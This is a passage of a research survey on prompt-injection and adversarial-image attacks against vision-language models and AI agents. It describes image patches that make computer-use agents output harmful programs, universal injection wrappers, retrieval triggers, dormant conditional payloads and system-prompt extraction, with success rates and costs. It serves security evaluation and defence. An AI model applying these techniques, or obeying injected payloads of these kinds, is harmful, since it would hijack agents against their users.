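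A single perturbation also worked on two models that shared a vision encoder but had different language models. It changed the answer to a question about the main object in 94.1% of cases on InstructBLIP and 89.9% on MiniGPT-4. The second figure overstates the perturbation's effect, because by the same measure MiniGPT-4 changed its answer in 42.5% of cases when Kim and colleagues asked twice about an unaltered picture. Mild JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads, cut the rate of changed answers from 96.1% to 49.3% on LLaVA-1.5, but only from 96.4% to 88.5% on Qwen2.5-VL.

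In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker also doesn't know which pictures will surround the altered ones. The attacker posts a few altered images online and can't control how many others the model will see, or in what order. Part of the optimisation makes the model draw more heavily on the altered pictures when it processes the clean ones, so that a few altered pictures can spoil the whole answer. Another part weakens the link between a picture and its number in the sequence, so that its position matters less.

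All of these attacks on vision-language models aim to make answers wrong. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) tested whether an image could also make a model output a phrase the attacker chose when the attacker did not know the user's question. Liu and Lao optimised an image over 60 harmless questions and several open models, then used a second method, AnyAttack, to turn it into faint noise that they could add to ordinary photographs. The noise disturbed 66.4% of 6,615 answers. Only 50 answers (0.76%) contained anything related to the chosen phrase, and two contained it word for word.

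The 66.4% is an average of two extremes. BLIP-2, which accounted for a third of the answers, showed no disturbance, even though it was among the models used to build the images. The other models' answers changed at least 99% of the time. The rate of successful injections also reflects this two-stage method more than it reflects what images can do in general, since Liu and Lao found that the conversion into noise erases part of the phrase. They note that earlier attacks without this step reported success rates of 80% or more against small open models, though mostly for other goals, such as bypassing safety training. Most of Liu and Lao's few successes came on pictures of screenshots or documents, which an agent that reads a screen routinely sees.

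| Source | Attacker's aim | Image | Prompt | Task | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Any wrong label | Unknown | None | Known | Known, with separate transfer tests |
| Athalye and colleagues | A chosen label | Known, viewing conditions unknown | None | Known | Known |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | Mismatch of picture and text | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
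| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | Mismatch of picture and text | Unknown | Unknown, one word replaced | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kim and colleagues | Any changed answer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Vision encoder known |
| Ishmam and colleagues | A wrong answer | Other images, their number and order unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Liu and Lao | A chosen phrase | Chosen by the attacker | Unknown | Questions about a picture | Tests include models used to build the image |

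### Malicious image patches

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard commands. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) built "malicious image patches", pictures that make such an agent output a harmful program. The attacker controls only a small part of the screen, either the middle of a desktop wallpaper or the picture in a social media post. The wallpaper patch was 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, about a seventh of the screenshot, and the social media patch was slightly smaller.

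The patch has to survive several processing steps. First, a screen parser finds the buttons, icons and text on the screenshot, draws numbered boxes around them and lists them in words. The software then shrinks the annotated screenshot to the size the model accepts. The model receives this image with roughly 4,000 to 6,000 tokens of text: the user's request, the system prompt, a record of earlier steps and the parser's list. The agent then runs any correctly formatted commands in the model's reply.

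Gradient methods calculate how a small change in each pixel affects the output, and they can't do this through the parser. So Aichberger and colleagues ran the parser first, then optimised the patch on the annotated screenshot. They chose a region where the parser drew no boxes and checked regularly that it still drew none there after the patch changed. They replaced the shrinking step with an approximation that gradients can pass through. They kept every pixel at a whole-number value within 25 of the original, on the 0-to-255 scale. The optimisation stopped once the model gave every token of the harmful program a probability above 99%.

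The tests used two programs, one that fills the computer's memory with junk and one that opens a pornographic website. An attack counted as successful only if the model's output matched the intended program exactly. Most tests used the instruction-tuned, 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision, an open-weights model.

Each of the first patches was built for one request and one screen. To make universal patches, Aichberger and colleagues optimised over every pairing of 12 requests with 12 screens, using eight random pairs at each step. They tested the patches on 12 other requests and 12 other screens. The ranges below cover different programs, settings and models. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at temperature 1 it samples tokens according to their predicted probabilities.

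| Patch built for | Tested on | Success at temperature 0 | Success at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, one screen | The same request and screen | 100% | 100% |
| One request, one screen | New requests, same screen | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One request, one screen | Same request, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | New requests and new screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | New requests, new screens and a new parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
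| 12 requests, 12 screens | A new request and new screens, after earlier steps | 42–67% | 38–45% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens, three models | New requests and screens on those models | 100% | 93–96% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens, three models | A fourth model | 0% | 0% |

This attacker lost little success by not knowing the request or the exact screen. At temperature 0, the universal patches did as well on new pairs of request and screen as a tailored patch did on its own pair, and at temperature 1 they lost 10 to 25 percentage points. The universal patches mainly required more computing time. Wallpaper patches needed about 20,000 optimisation steps when universal and 600 when tailored, and social media patches needed 28,000 and 3,000.

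Patches built for one screen failed completely on others, but many still worked with new requests. This is probably because a new request changes only a few words in an input of several thousand tokens, while a new screen changes both the picture and the parser's list.

In the test with earlier steps, the user asked for a summary of the latest posts on a social media site, and the agent had to open a browser and find the site before it saw the patch. At temperature 0, the attack succeeded between 42% and 67% of the time, down from 100% in the test on new screens. The record of earlier steps may have made the input less like the ones used to build the patch. This test is more relevant to most attackers than one in which the agent sees the patch immediately, because an agent usually takes some steps before it reaches a stranger's post.

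The most important negative result is the patch's failure on the fourth model, the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision without instruction training. The patch failed even though the three models used to build it included the instruction-trained version of the same model. The patch slightly raised the probability of the harmful program, but the model never produced it.

### Patches on live web pages

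An attack can fail even after the model produces the attacker's text. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed patches on web pages and measured how often the attack succeeded at each stage. They combined 15 harmful goals, two kinds of page and four harmless user tasks, and ran each combination on five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They optimised each patch on the model it would attack. Across the 600 cases, the model produced the attacker's text in 84.5%, the agent's software recognised it as the intended action in 47.0%, and the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted in 20.3%.

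The model UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the attacker's text in every case, but no attack on it took effect because the agent clicked in the wrong places or repeated actions. Qwen3.5-4B was the easiest to attack, with 55.8% of attacks taking full effect. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the losses to differences between the stored screenshots used for training and live pages, where cropping, compression and small layout changes alter the patch.

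These losses don't transfer directly to Aichberger and colleagues' patches, which make the model output a complete program in the agent's own command format. In *AgentHijack*, the agent has to open a terminal and then type the command, so the attack has more chances to fail. But all four of the harmless tasks in *AgentHijack* also required a terminal, which probably helped the attacker. The 20.3% may therefore be too high for a user who only wants a page summarised.

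Liu and colleagues also moved a patch to eight positions around the one it was built for. It produced the attacker's text in 11 of 12 cases at the original position and in none of 96 at the others. Athalye and colleagues would have predicted this failure, because the patch was built for a fixed position. An attacker could include random positions in the optimisation, as Athalye and colleagues did with angles and distances. Neither study of patches tried this, and the patch might then need to be larger or more visible.

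### What carries over to commercial agents

Both studies of patches assume the attacker can compute gradients on the victim's model. This rules out a direct attack on the leading agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose weights are secret. An attacker would have to build the patch on other models and hope it transfers, which is unlikely to work with this method because it failed on a close relative of the training models. Aichberger and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also failed to transfer adversarial images between vision-language models.

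Some image attacks work on closed models. Liu and Lao say AnyAttack's noise transfers to leading commercial systems without retraining. But AnyAttack makes a model mistake one picture for another, while an attacker who wants an agent to run a program needs the model to get every token right. In the other studies, the universal perturbations that transferred best were also judged by the loosest definitions of success, such as any wrong label or any changed answer, so their transfer rates are poor evidence that a patch could take control of a commercial agent.

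The held-out tests were also easier than the word "unseen" suggests. In the wallpaper tests, every new screen had the same background picture, and the icons were in different places but never covered the patch. In the social media tests, the site was the same and the post with the patch always came first. The new requests came from the same 12 kinds of task as the old ones, and some pairs were nearly identical. For example, one request in each set was to count the days between two dates and save the answer in a file called numdays.txt. The system prompt, the command format and the screen resolution never changed.

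The tests therefore show that a patch can work across ordinary variation within one known product, but not that it would work in a product with a different system prompt or screen size. This limitation matters less if the product runs an open model and the attacker can install a copy, because the attacker can then practise on the real system prompt and command format. Maria's employer would be more exposed if it used a popular open-source agent with default settings than if it had customised one.

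Aichberger and colleagues suggest that vendors randomly crop, blur or recompress each screenshot as a partial defence, though this could also make the agent less accurate. Testers should measure the defence against patches built with it in mind, because an attacker can include a known random transformation in the average, as Athalye and colleagues point out. This applies even to random shifts, which look promising because shifted patches failed sharply in *AgentHijack*. A more robust option, also from Aichberger and colleagues, is a separate checker that receives only the user's request and the agent's next action, so a patch on the screen can't affect it directly.

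Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a low success rate could be dangerous, because with hundreds of millions of users, a one-in-a-million rate would compromise hundreds of computers. But customers of one product usually share a model, so attacks on them would tend to succeed or fail together, as with the shared filter in the earlier example. A vendor whose agent runs on a public model should therefore plan for many successes at once. If an agent's weights are secret, attackers can more easily use readable on-screen instructions, like those in *VPI-Bench*, because writing them requires no access to the model.

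## Text built to work on unseen tasks, inputs and queries

An attacker without a model's weights can still search for text that works, using only the model's replies. Text also survives the resizing and compression that ruin many adversarial images. Researchers have built text payloads for attackers who don't know the user's task, the other documents in the model's context, their order, or the exact wording of the query that will retrieve the payload.

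Universal injections from 2024 covered few of these unknowns. Neural Exec, by Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, searched for strings that make a model carry out an instruction hidden in a retrieved passage. According to Wang and colleagues, *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues, is among the attacks that assume the attacker controls all the outside data. Most tests of automated injection used simple tasks such as summarising a text, where the attacker only has to change what the model writes. Hijacking an agent is harder, because the attacker has to make it call a particular tool with the right arguments.

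### Gradient search and tree search

Hofer and colleagues adapted two jailbreaking methods to AgentDojo. The first, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), needs the model's weights. Its payload states the attacker's goal in plain words, with 15 adjustable tokens before it and 15 after. At each of 800 steps, GCG uses gradients to estimate which token swaps would make the agent more likely to give a chosen reply, a sentence agreeing to the attacker's goal. It then tries 256 candidates and keeps the best. Aiming for the exact tool call instead succeeded less often in a smaller test (about 5% against 13%), probably because one wrong character can break the call.

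The second method, tree of attacks with pruning (TAP), needs only the agent's replies. One language model writes several payloads, and another rates how far the agent complied with each, from 1 to 10. The search keeps up to eight of the best, and the first model revises them using the score, the agent's reply and any tool calls. This repeats for up to five rounds. In the main tests, GPT-5 wrote the payloads and GPT-5-mini rated them.

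Each method has a single-task version and a universal version. The universal version searches for a wrapper, which is text that goes before and after any attacker goal. The search used 18 pairs of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo's office, banking and Slack workplaces, and none from its travel agency. Hofer and colleagues then scored both versions on 80 pairs, made from five user tasks and four attacker goals in each of the four workplaces.

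Some of the 80 pairs reuse tasks or goals from the practice set, so the overall universal rate only partly measures success on unseen cases. The wrapper has to work with any goal, which is harder than what Maria's stranger needs, because the stranger has one goal and could fit the wording to it.

### Unseen tasks and an unseen workplace

Universal and single-task TAP nearly tied on the small open model Qwen3-4B (45.2% and 44.6%) and on GPT-5 (4.7% and 4.5%). On Qwen3-4B, GCG reached only 24.1% and 23.0%, although it had access to the weights.

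In the held-out travel agency, universal TAP lost little of its success rate on Qwen3-4B but never succeeded on GPT-5. Its average over the two models there was about 21%, so its rate on Qwen3-4B must have been around 42%. In the practised workplaces, however, the wrappers did at least as well on GPT-5 with new combinations of task and goal as with familiar ones.

GPT-5's overall 4.7% is an average of 0% on travel, which supplies a quarter of the 80 pairs, and about 6.3% on the rest. Excluding travel also raises the universal wrappers' success rate over four attempts from 30% (24 of 80 pairs) to 40% (24 of 60). The higher figures are closer to the position of a stranger who knows that Maria's assistant handles mail, because that stranger would practise on mail tasks. The 0% is more relevant to someone who posts a payload online without knowing what kind of agent will read it. All of these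 universal results rest on only four wrappers per model, one from each of four searches.

The wording of the successful payloads may explain why travel was different. Many of those that worked on Qwen3-4B claimed authority, for instance by posing as a system alert, which requires no knowledge of the task. Such claims mostly failed on GPT-5. The payloads that worked on GPT-5 had to fit the task at least roughly, because they either looked like part of the data, such as payment details on a bill the user had asked it to read, or presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to finish before the user's task could go ahead.

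### Why knowing the task did not help

An informed attacker can always use the general payload, but single-task TAP did not include the universal wrappers among its candidates. If it had included them and measured every candidate accurately, it would have done at least as well as the wrappers did.

The size of the gap also depends on which model writes the payloads. Hofer and colleagues repeated every TAP experiment with the weaker GPT-5-mini writing them.

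| Writer | Target | Single-task | Universal | Apparent gain from knowing the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B | 44.6% | 45.2% | −0.6 points |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 10.7% | 25.9 points |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | −0.2 points |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 2.8% | 0.4% | 2.4 points |

On Qwen3-4B, the attacker's benefit from knowing the task depended on the writer. Knowing the task more than tripled the attacker's success with the weaker writer but added nothing with the stronger one. The weaker writer could produce a decent payload for a task it could see but struggled to write one that worked on many tasks. Some of its failures were refusals. About 47% of its final payloads were empty or contained a refusal, and this fell to about 23% after the researchers reworded its instructions. A few drafts warned the target that it was reading an injection.

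Errors by the judge may also have hurt the single-task searches more than the universal ones. On Qwen3-4B, only 52% of the attempts that the judge rated as successes passed AgentDojo's check. A single-task search stops once one payload scores well enough on one case, so a few inflated ratings can end it too early, whereas a universal search stops only when 80% of its practice pairs pass. Hofer and colleagues don't test this explanation. They suggest instead that practising on varied tasks helps a search escape local optima, which are payloads that no small change improves even though much better ones exist.

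GCG's gradients seem to be poor guides to which tokens to swap. In two workplaces, replacing GCG's suggested swaps with random ones gave a success rate of about 33%, compared with 25% for the original. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) tested 50 prompts and found that searches with and without gradient guidance did equally well when averaged over several starting points. An attacker with complete knowledge of a model may therefore be unable to make much use of it.

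With TAP, the universal search also had more computing time per payload, about 2.4 hours compared with 0.6 for a tailored one. But tailoring a payload to each of the 80 pairs would take about 48 hours, so the universal attack needed about a twentieth of the computing time for the whole set.

### Moving a payload to another model

Hofer and colleagues also tested GCG payloads built on Qwen3-4B against seven other models, using 20 pairs on which the payloads had worked at least sometimes.

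| Target | Single-task payloads | Universal payloads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The tailored payloads did better than the universal ones on the source model but worse on every other Qwen model. Tuning on many tasks may have made the universal ones less dependent on quirks of the source model. Neither kind worked well outside the Qwen family.

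This experiment tested only GCG, whose payloads surround the goal with near-random strings, so it doesn't show that readable payloads from TAP would also fail to transfer. It would not be surprising if they did, since the claims of authority that worked on Qwen3-4B mostly failed on GPT-5. But an attacker could practise TAP on a model closer to the target.

### Unknown documents in an unknown order

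*ObliInjection*, the attack on review summaries by Wang and colleagues, is built for an attacker who doesn't know the other reviews or their order. Let x be the payload, r the reply the attacker wants, s a stand-in for the developer's instruction, D a random selection of stand-in reviews and π a random ordering. The attacker looks for the x that minimises

L(x) = E[−log P(r | s, π(D ∪ {x}))],

where the average E is over both the selection and the order. Wang and colleagues call this the order-oblivious loss.

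A long list has too many possible orderings to compute this average exactly. Each step of the search therefore estimates it from a few random orderings, so a payload can score well by luck. The search algorithm, orderGCG, keeps the five best payloads found so far and scores them again on new samples in every round. It averages all of each payload's scores, so a payload that was only lucky loses its place as its scores accumulate.

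Wang and colleagues tested the attack on seven open models and three kinds of task. The payload was one source among roughly 100 product reviews, six news articles or ten reference passages. The table gives average success rates, including for versions of the attack with one part removed.

| Attack | Reviews | News | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.0% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Tuned on one fixed order | 90.8% | 85.3% | 91.0% |
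| Ordinary GCG search | 28.0% | 61.5% | 55.7% |
| Neural Exec | 7.1% | 36.5% | 20.5% |

Allowing for unknown order added 8 to 13 percentage points, while the better search added 37 to 71. A payload tuned on one arbitrary order still worked in at least 85% of cases. Wang and colleagues' table therefore suggests that earlier attacks did poorly more because their search was weak than because they ignored the order, which is the reason the paper gives.

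Other gaps in the attacker's knowledge had similarly little effect. Payloads tuned on ten products, news events or questions succeeded 96% to 98% of the time on 90 others. The attacker practised with ten stand-in reviews, although the real list had 100. When the attacker used a shorter, less detailed stand-in for the instruction, the average success rate on reviews fell from 99% to 89%.

Lack of access to the target model mattered much more. Payloads tuned on five open models succeeded only 24.0% of the time on GPT-4o. When the attacker could also read the token probabilities that GPT-4o's interface returned, success rose to 95.2% after about 120,000 queries. The resulting payloads also worked 87.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wang and colleagues' attacker could therefore guess the context well enough but needed some access to a capable commercial model.

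These rates are for an easy goal, since the model only had to produce a fixed verdict, such as that the product is useless, and any answer containing the key word counted as a success. The payload was also always in the input, whereas a shop with thousands of reviews might give its summariser only a sample, which might not include the attacker's review.

### Getting retrieved

Many assistants find documents through an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The system embeds the user's question, ranks the stored documents by similarity and gives the language model the top few. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hostile document would be retrieved this way, using 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents and 100 questions for each. An ordinary payload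 never reached the top five in any collection.

They then put a short trigger, usually ten tokens long, in front of the payload to raise its similarity to the question. The search for a trigger starts with every token equally likely at each position. Each round draws 5,000 triggers, scores them, keeps the top fifth and makes the tokens in that fifth more likely in the next round. Thirty rounds take 150,000 calls to the embedding model and cost about $0.21 at OpenAI's prices. In seven of the collections, triggers of five to ten tokens put the payload in the top five almost every time. Two harder collections needed about 15 tokens to get it there more than 80% of the time.

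The attacker in this study knows the question, and the only uncertainty is how it will be worded. Chang, Bao and colleagues call their queries natural because users don't have to include special words or ask for their latest email, but the attack builds a separate trigger for each query. Paraphrasing the question lowered retrieval by less than 10% in most collections, and an attacker who tuned the trigger on several paraphrases recovered the loss. In the tests on agents, the agent often rewrote the question before searching, and the triggers still worked almost every time. A question on a different subject would probably need a different trigger.

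The attacker also has to know or guess which embedding model the system uses. On a collection of finance questions, triggers built on OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across eight embedding models. Triggers built on the other models reached the top five on OpenAI's model at most 30% of the time.

The tests on agents used real emails from Enron. A language model read one user's mail history and wrote ten questions the user might often ask, and the attacker planted one email for each question. The table compares the attack's success when the researchers assumed the agent read the payload with its success when the agent had to find the payload. "Trigger and question" means the email also contained the user's question word for word.

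| Attacker's goal | Model | Assumed read | Trigger | Trigger and question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a phishing link in outgoing mail | GPT-4o | 77% | 66% | 84% |
| Make the email copy itself onwards | GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 46% | 64% |
| Run hostile code, single agent | GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 26% | 22% |
| Run hostile code, team of agents | GPT-4o | 58% | 72% | 80% |
| Run hostile code, team of agents | GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 42% | 36% |

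For an ordinary payload, a test that assumes exposure can greatly overstate the risk, since the 11 collections suggest that the agent would rarely find it. For an optimised payload, the test can overstate or understate the risk. The agent found these emails every time, so the differences in the table arose after retrieval. Chang, Bao and colleagues suggest that a closer match to the question also makes the agent more likely to act on the email, which fits some rows but not the last one. Each figure comes from about 50 runs, so small differences mean little. Here too, testers can't simply multiply the result by the chance of exposure, because the words that get a payload retrieved also change how the model responds to it.

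An attacker who doesn't know Maria's question could send one email for each question she is likely to ask. Ten triggers would cost about two dollars, although ten odd-looking emails would be easier to notice than one. The study didn't test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or re-rank results with a second model. Either method might filter out some triggers.

### An attack that assumes the full context

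Pandya and colleagues, by contrast, designed their attack, ASTRA, for an attacker who has the model's weights and knows every word of the context. They call this assumption "often unrealistic" but use it because it gives the strongest attacker, and because the designers of StruQ and SecAlign, the two defences they attack, used the same setting in their own evaluations.

When a language model produces a token, each of its attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens, which controls how much each token contributes. ASTRA searches for extra tokens that shift this weight onto the attacker's instruction, on the assumption that a model would follow an instruction if it attended to nothing else. It prioritizes heads whose weights strongly affect the probability of the attacker's chosen reply. Ordinary GCG then refines the extra tokens.

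The attacker tried to make the model begin its answer with "Hacked". The table gives success rates on 40 prompts against models trained with SecAlign.

| Adjustable tokens | Llama 3 8B, GCG | Llama 3 8B, ASTRA | Mistral 7B, GCG | Mistral 7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, all after the instruction | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25, of which 5 before it | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 35, of which 15 before it | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

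SecAlign's designers reported that it stopped almost all GCG attacks that placed 20 tokens after the instruction. Adding five tokens nearly tripled GCG's success on Llama 3, though a change in the tokens' position may explain much of the increase. Hofer and colleagues used 30 tokens in both positions they compared, and found about 14% success with tokens on both sides of the goal and 3% with all of them after it.

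ASTRA tuned its payloads to the prompts it attacked, so these rates apply to an attacker who knows those prompts, but they don't show that the attacker needed that knowledge. Wang and colleagues' payloads, built without the real instruction or the other reviews, succeeded 63.8% of the time against SecAlign on Llama 3 8B. The two tests used different tasks and goals, so the difference between their rates doesn't measure how much the context helped. They do show that hiding the context would not have made this defence secure. Someone could test ASTRA on unseen contexts by averaging its attention score over stand-in prompts, as *ObliInjection* does with its loss.

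### Attack writers trained by trial and error

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. Its system, AutoInject, trains a small language model to write text that is placed after a plainly stated goal. Almost every early attempt fails, and if all attempts earn zero, the small model has nothing to learn from. A second model therefore compares each new attempt with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to work. The reward includes this estimate, so the small model can improve before its first success.

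AutoInject gets up to 260 tries at each pair of task and goal, and its main results come from those same pairs. On AgentDojo's 949 cases, it succeeded 58.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best of six stock templates. The rates against GPT-5-nano were 11.5% and 1.6%. These tests left nothing unknown to the attacker, so they measure how well an informed attacker does with many retries.

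AutoInject also outperformed TAP on Qwen3-4B, with 42.5% against 36.6%, but the TAP figure comes from Hofer and colleagues' weaker writer model. With GPT-5 as the writer, single-task TAP reached 44.6%, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning beats tree search with a strong model.

To model an attacker who can't practise on the target, Chen and colleagues took text that AutoInject had developed against GPT-5-nano and reused it elsewhere. They compared it with RL-Hammer, a 2025 system by Wen and colleagues that trains an attack writer on one set of tasks and then uses it on others. RL-Hammer's training used 114 banking cases and 3,900 queries, while AutoInject's text came from five banking tasks with at most 260 queries each.

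In the first comparison, the attacker's goal stayed the same while the user's request varied across all 16 of AgentDojo's banking tasks. AutoInject succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and RL-Hammer 22.9%, but both succeeded less than 8% of the time on three other models. Because the test used every banking task, it included those used in training, and the main thing held out was the model.

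The second comparison used eight pairs from all four workplaces. AutoInject's success ranged from 10.0% on GPT-5-nano to 55.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. RL-Hammer reached 25.0% on GPT-5-nano by succeeding on the two banking pairs and failing on the other six. Universal TAP had failed similarly on GPT-5 in the travel agency. Eight pairs are too few for a reliable ranking. AutoInject had reached only 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash in the first comparison, so the choice of cases clearly matters a great deal. RL-Hammer might also have done better with training in more than one workplace.

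Some text generalized further than its training required. AutoInject repeatedly produced one nonsense word, and payloads containing it compromised up to 70 pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Chen and colleagues had trouble testing Claude Haiku 4.5 because it kept asking for clarification before acting. GPT-5 often did the same in Hofer and colleagues' tests. AgentDojo has no simulated user to answer, so the attack fails. A real user in a hurry might approve the action, and the benchmark would then understate the risk.

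### Which unknowns the tests held out

| Attack | Held out in the test | Given to the attacker or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task GCG and TAP | Nothing | The task, its data and the agent's tools |
| Universal GCG and TAP | Some tasks and goals, one workplace | The agent's tools and prompt templates |
| *ObliInjection* | The instruction, the other documents and their order, and 90 of 100 tasks | The type of task, and that the model reads the payload |
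| Neural Exec, as tested by Wang and colleagues | The instruction, the other documents and their order | The type of task, and that the model reads the payload |
| Retrieval triggers | The other documents, and in separate tests the question's wording or the embedding model | The question's meaning |
| ASTRA, main results | Nothing | The full context and the model's weights |
| AutoInject, main results | Nothing | The task, and whether each try worked |
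| AutoInject and RL-Hammer, reused text | The model, or most of the tasks, or both | The agent's general design |

Only in the retrieval study does the payload have to compete with other documents to be read, and there the attacker knows the question. The studies that hide the task place the payload directly in the agent's path. None of these studies tests an attacker like Maria's stranger, whose email has to be retrieved by the search and who doesn't know what she will ask. A tester could do this by fixing a small set of emails in advance, adding them to mailboxes the attacker has never seen and running requests drawn from real use.

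### Instructions that wait for the right request

A conditional payload has no effect until a suitable request arrives. It leaves the choice to the model, which has Maria's request in its context when it reads the email. Hofer and colleagues similarly argue that the tool names and other details a universal attack needs are usually already in the context, so the payload only has to get the model to use them.

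In the original example with three equally likely requests, the general payload succeeds with probability 0.30, and a payload tailored to the actual request succeeds with probability 0.60. Suppose one email contains a separate instruction for each request and the model always picks the right one. If each instruction works as well as it would alone, the uninformed attacker also succeeds with probability 0.60, so knowing the request in advance gives no advantage. The longer text would probably be less effective or easier to detect. But even if each instruction's success probability fell to 0.40, the combined email would still succeed more often than the general payload.

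An attacker can instead write text that targets one rare type of request and does nothing otherwise. If 2% of requests are of that type and the payload works on 60% of those, it succeeds in 1.2% of sessions. But if the payload sits in a shared document that the agent reads in 100 separate sessions, the chance of at least one success is about 70%, assuming the outcomes are independent. A benchmark that pairs the document with a few unrelated requests would probably record no successes.

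The condition that activates an attack doesn't have to be in its text. The search system keeps an email with a retrieval trigger out of the model's context until someone asks a matching question, so a filter that looks for conditional wording would find none. Other attacks depend on the user typing particular trigger words. Chang, Bao and colleagues consider that unrealistic when the words come from optimisation, because no ordinary user would type them.

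To measure the effect of a dormant payload, testers have to run the request that activates it and weight the result by how often users make that request. If they don't know which request activates it, they can test each suspicious document with a wide range of common requests, but they may miss a rare trigger.

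## How attackers learn a hidden context

An attacker who doesn't know the context can use queries, computing time or money to find out about it, sometimes at the risk of being noticed. What the attacker can learn depends on whether the hidden fact is the same for every user of the product or specific to one user.

### Learning a model from its answers

Researchers first studied this with classifiers. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) recommends comparing black-box attacks by the number of queries they need and by how much information each answer contains.

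In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues describe an attacker who makes up inputs, has the target label them and trains a substitute model on the results. The substitute is a copy of the target that the attacker can inspect. The attacker uses its gradients to design inputs that the target will probably misclassify too. With 800 queries for training the substitute, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 89% on one hosted by Google.

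Fewer queries give a less faithful substitute. One way of sampling the training inputs cut the queries needed for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600, but lowered the substitute's agreement with the target from 89% to 83% of test inputs. The substitute doesn't have to be the same type of model as the target. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic regression could each stand in for every type of classifier tested except decision trees.

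*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas et al., 2018) studied three restrictions that real services impose. In the query-limited setting, the attacker can make only a limited number of queries. In the partial-information setting, the service returns scores for only the few most likely labels. In the label-only setting, it returns labels without scores. The attacker can still estimate a score by adding random noise to an image many times and checking how often the desired label appears, but this takes many more queries. Maria's stranger learns even less from an attack on her assistant, because a failed email usually gets no answer.

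### What queries can't reveal

A substitute model works because the service treats everyone's inputs the same way. An agent's reply, however, also depends on the session's context. When the stranger queries the assistant from their own account, that context contains the stranger's request and files, so the replies do not depend on what Maria asked today. In the earlier notation, the probability p(y|c) of reply y is the same for every possible request c from Maria, so the additive leakage about her request is zero, however many queries the stranger sends.

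The stranger can learn part of Maria's context by querying an assistant that shares a data source with hers. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* describes an attacker who sends ordinary requests to an agent, sees only its final answers and tries to reconstruct the database or document collection behind one of its tools. Across six collections, the attack recovered an average of 74.3% of the records when the attacker had rough descriptions of the agent's other tools, and 66.3% without them. If Maria's assistant used the same product manual as her employer's public help agent, the stranger could probably learn much of the manual, but not which page she needed today.

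### Documentation and source code

Published material is the easiest source to use and the most accurate, since it can contain the exact text of a system prompt or tool definition. xAI has published the system prompt of its assistant Grok, and the prompts of Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI are in their source code. Attackers can sometimes also extract unpublished prompts from software that a vendor distributes. *Just Ask* cites a project that recovered prompts from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by unpacking the installed program.

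Source code also shows how outside text moves through an agent. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated auditor on 72 known vulnerabilities in 12 open-source agent projects, without telling it where they were. One part of the auditor reads the code and lists routes by which outside input could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command. A second part tries those routes on a running copy of the agent.

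Over three runs, the first part, the auditor, found 71.8% of the routes, and the whole system exploited 59.3% of the vulnerabilities. The system used an average of 108,000 tokens and about seven and a half minutes per case. Codex, running the same model, exploited 38.4%, or 46.3% when it had the same token limit per case. When Liang and colleagues supplied a description of the vulnerability, the second part succeeded in 88.0% of cases, so much of the difficulty lies in finding the route. In the one project where the researchers checked every reported route by hand, two of the auditor's five were wrong.

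Liang and colleagues call this an authorised audit and say it does not represent a typical outside attacker. That is true of a closed product, but anyone can download and run these 12 projects. A better reason for caution is that only 13 of the 72 cases begin with content the agent retrieves, such as a document. In the others, the attacker uses an interface directly, which Maria's stranger can't do.

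### System prompts and tool lists

An attacker may be able to get a hidden system prompt by talking to the model. *Just Ask* uses an agent that chooses among 28 conversational strategies and makes up to 20 attempts per model. By the paper's own standard, the agent succeeded on all 41 models tested, after an average of 2.8 turns of conversation (4.8 for models with secret weights).

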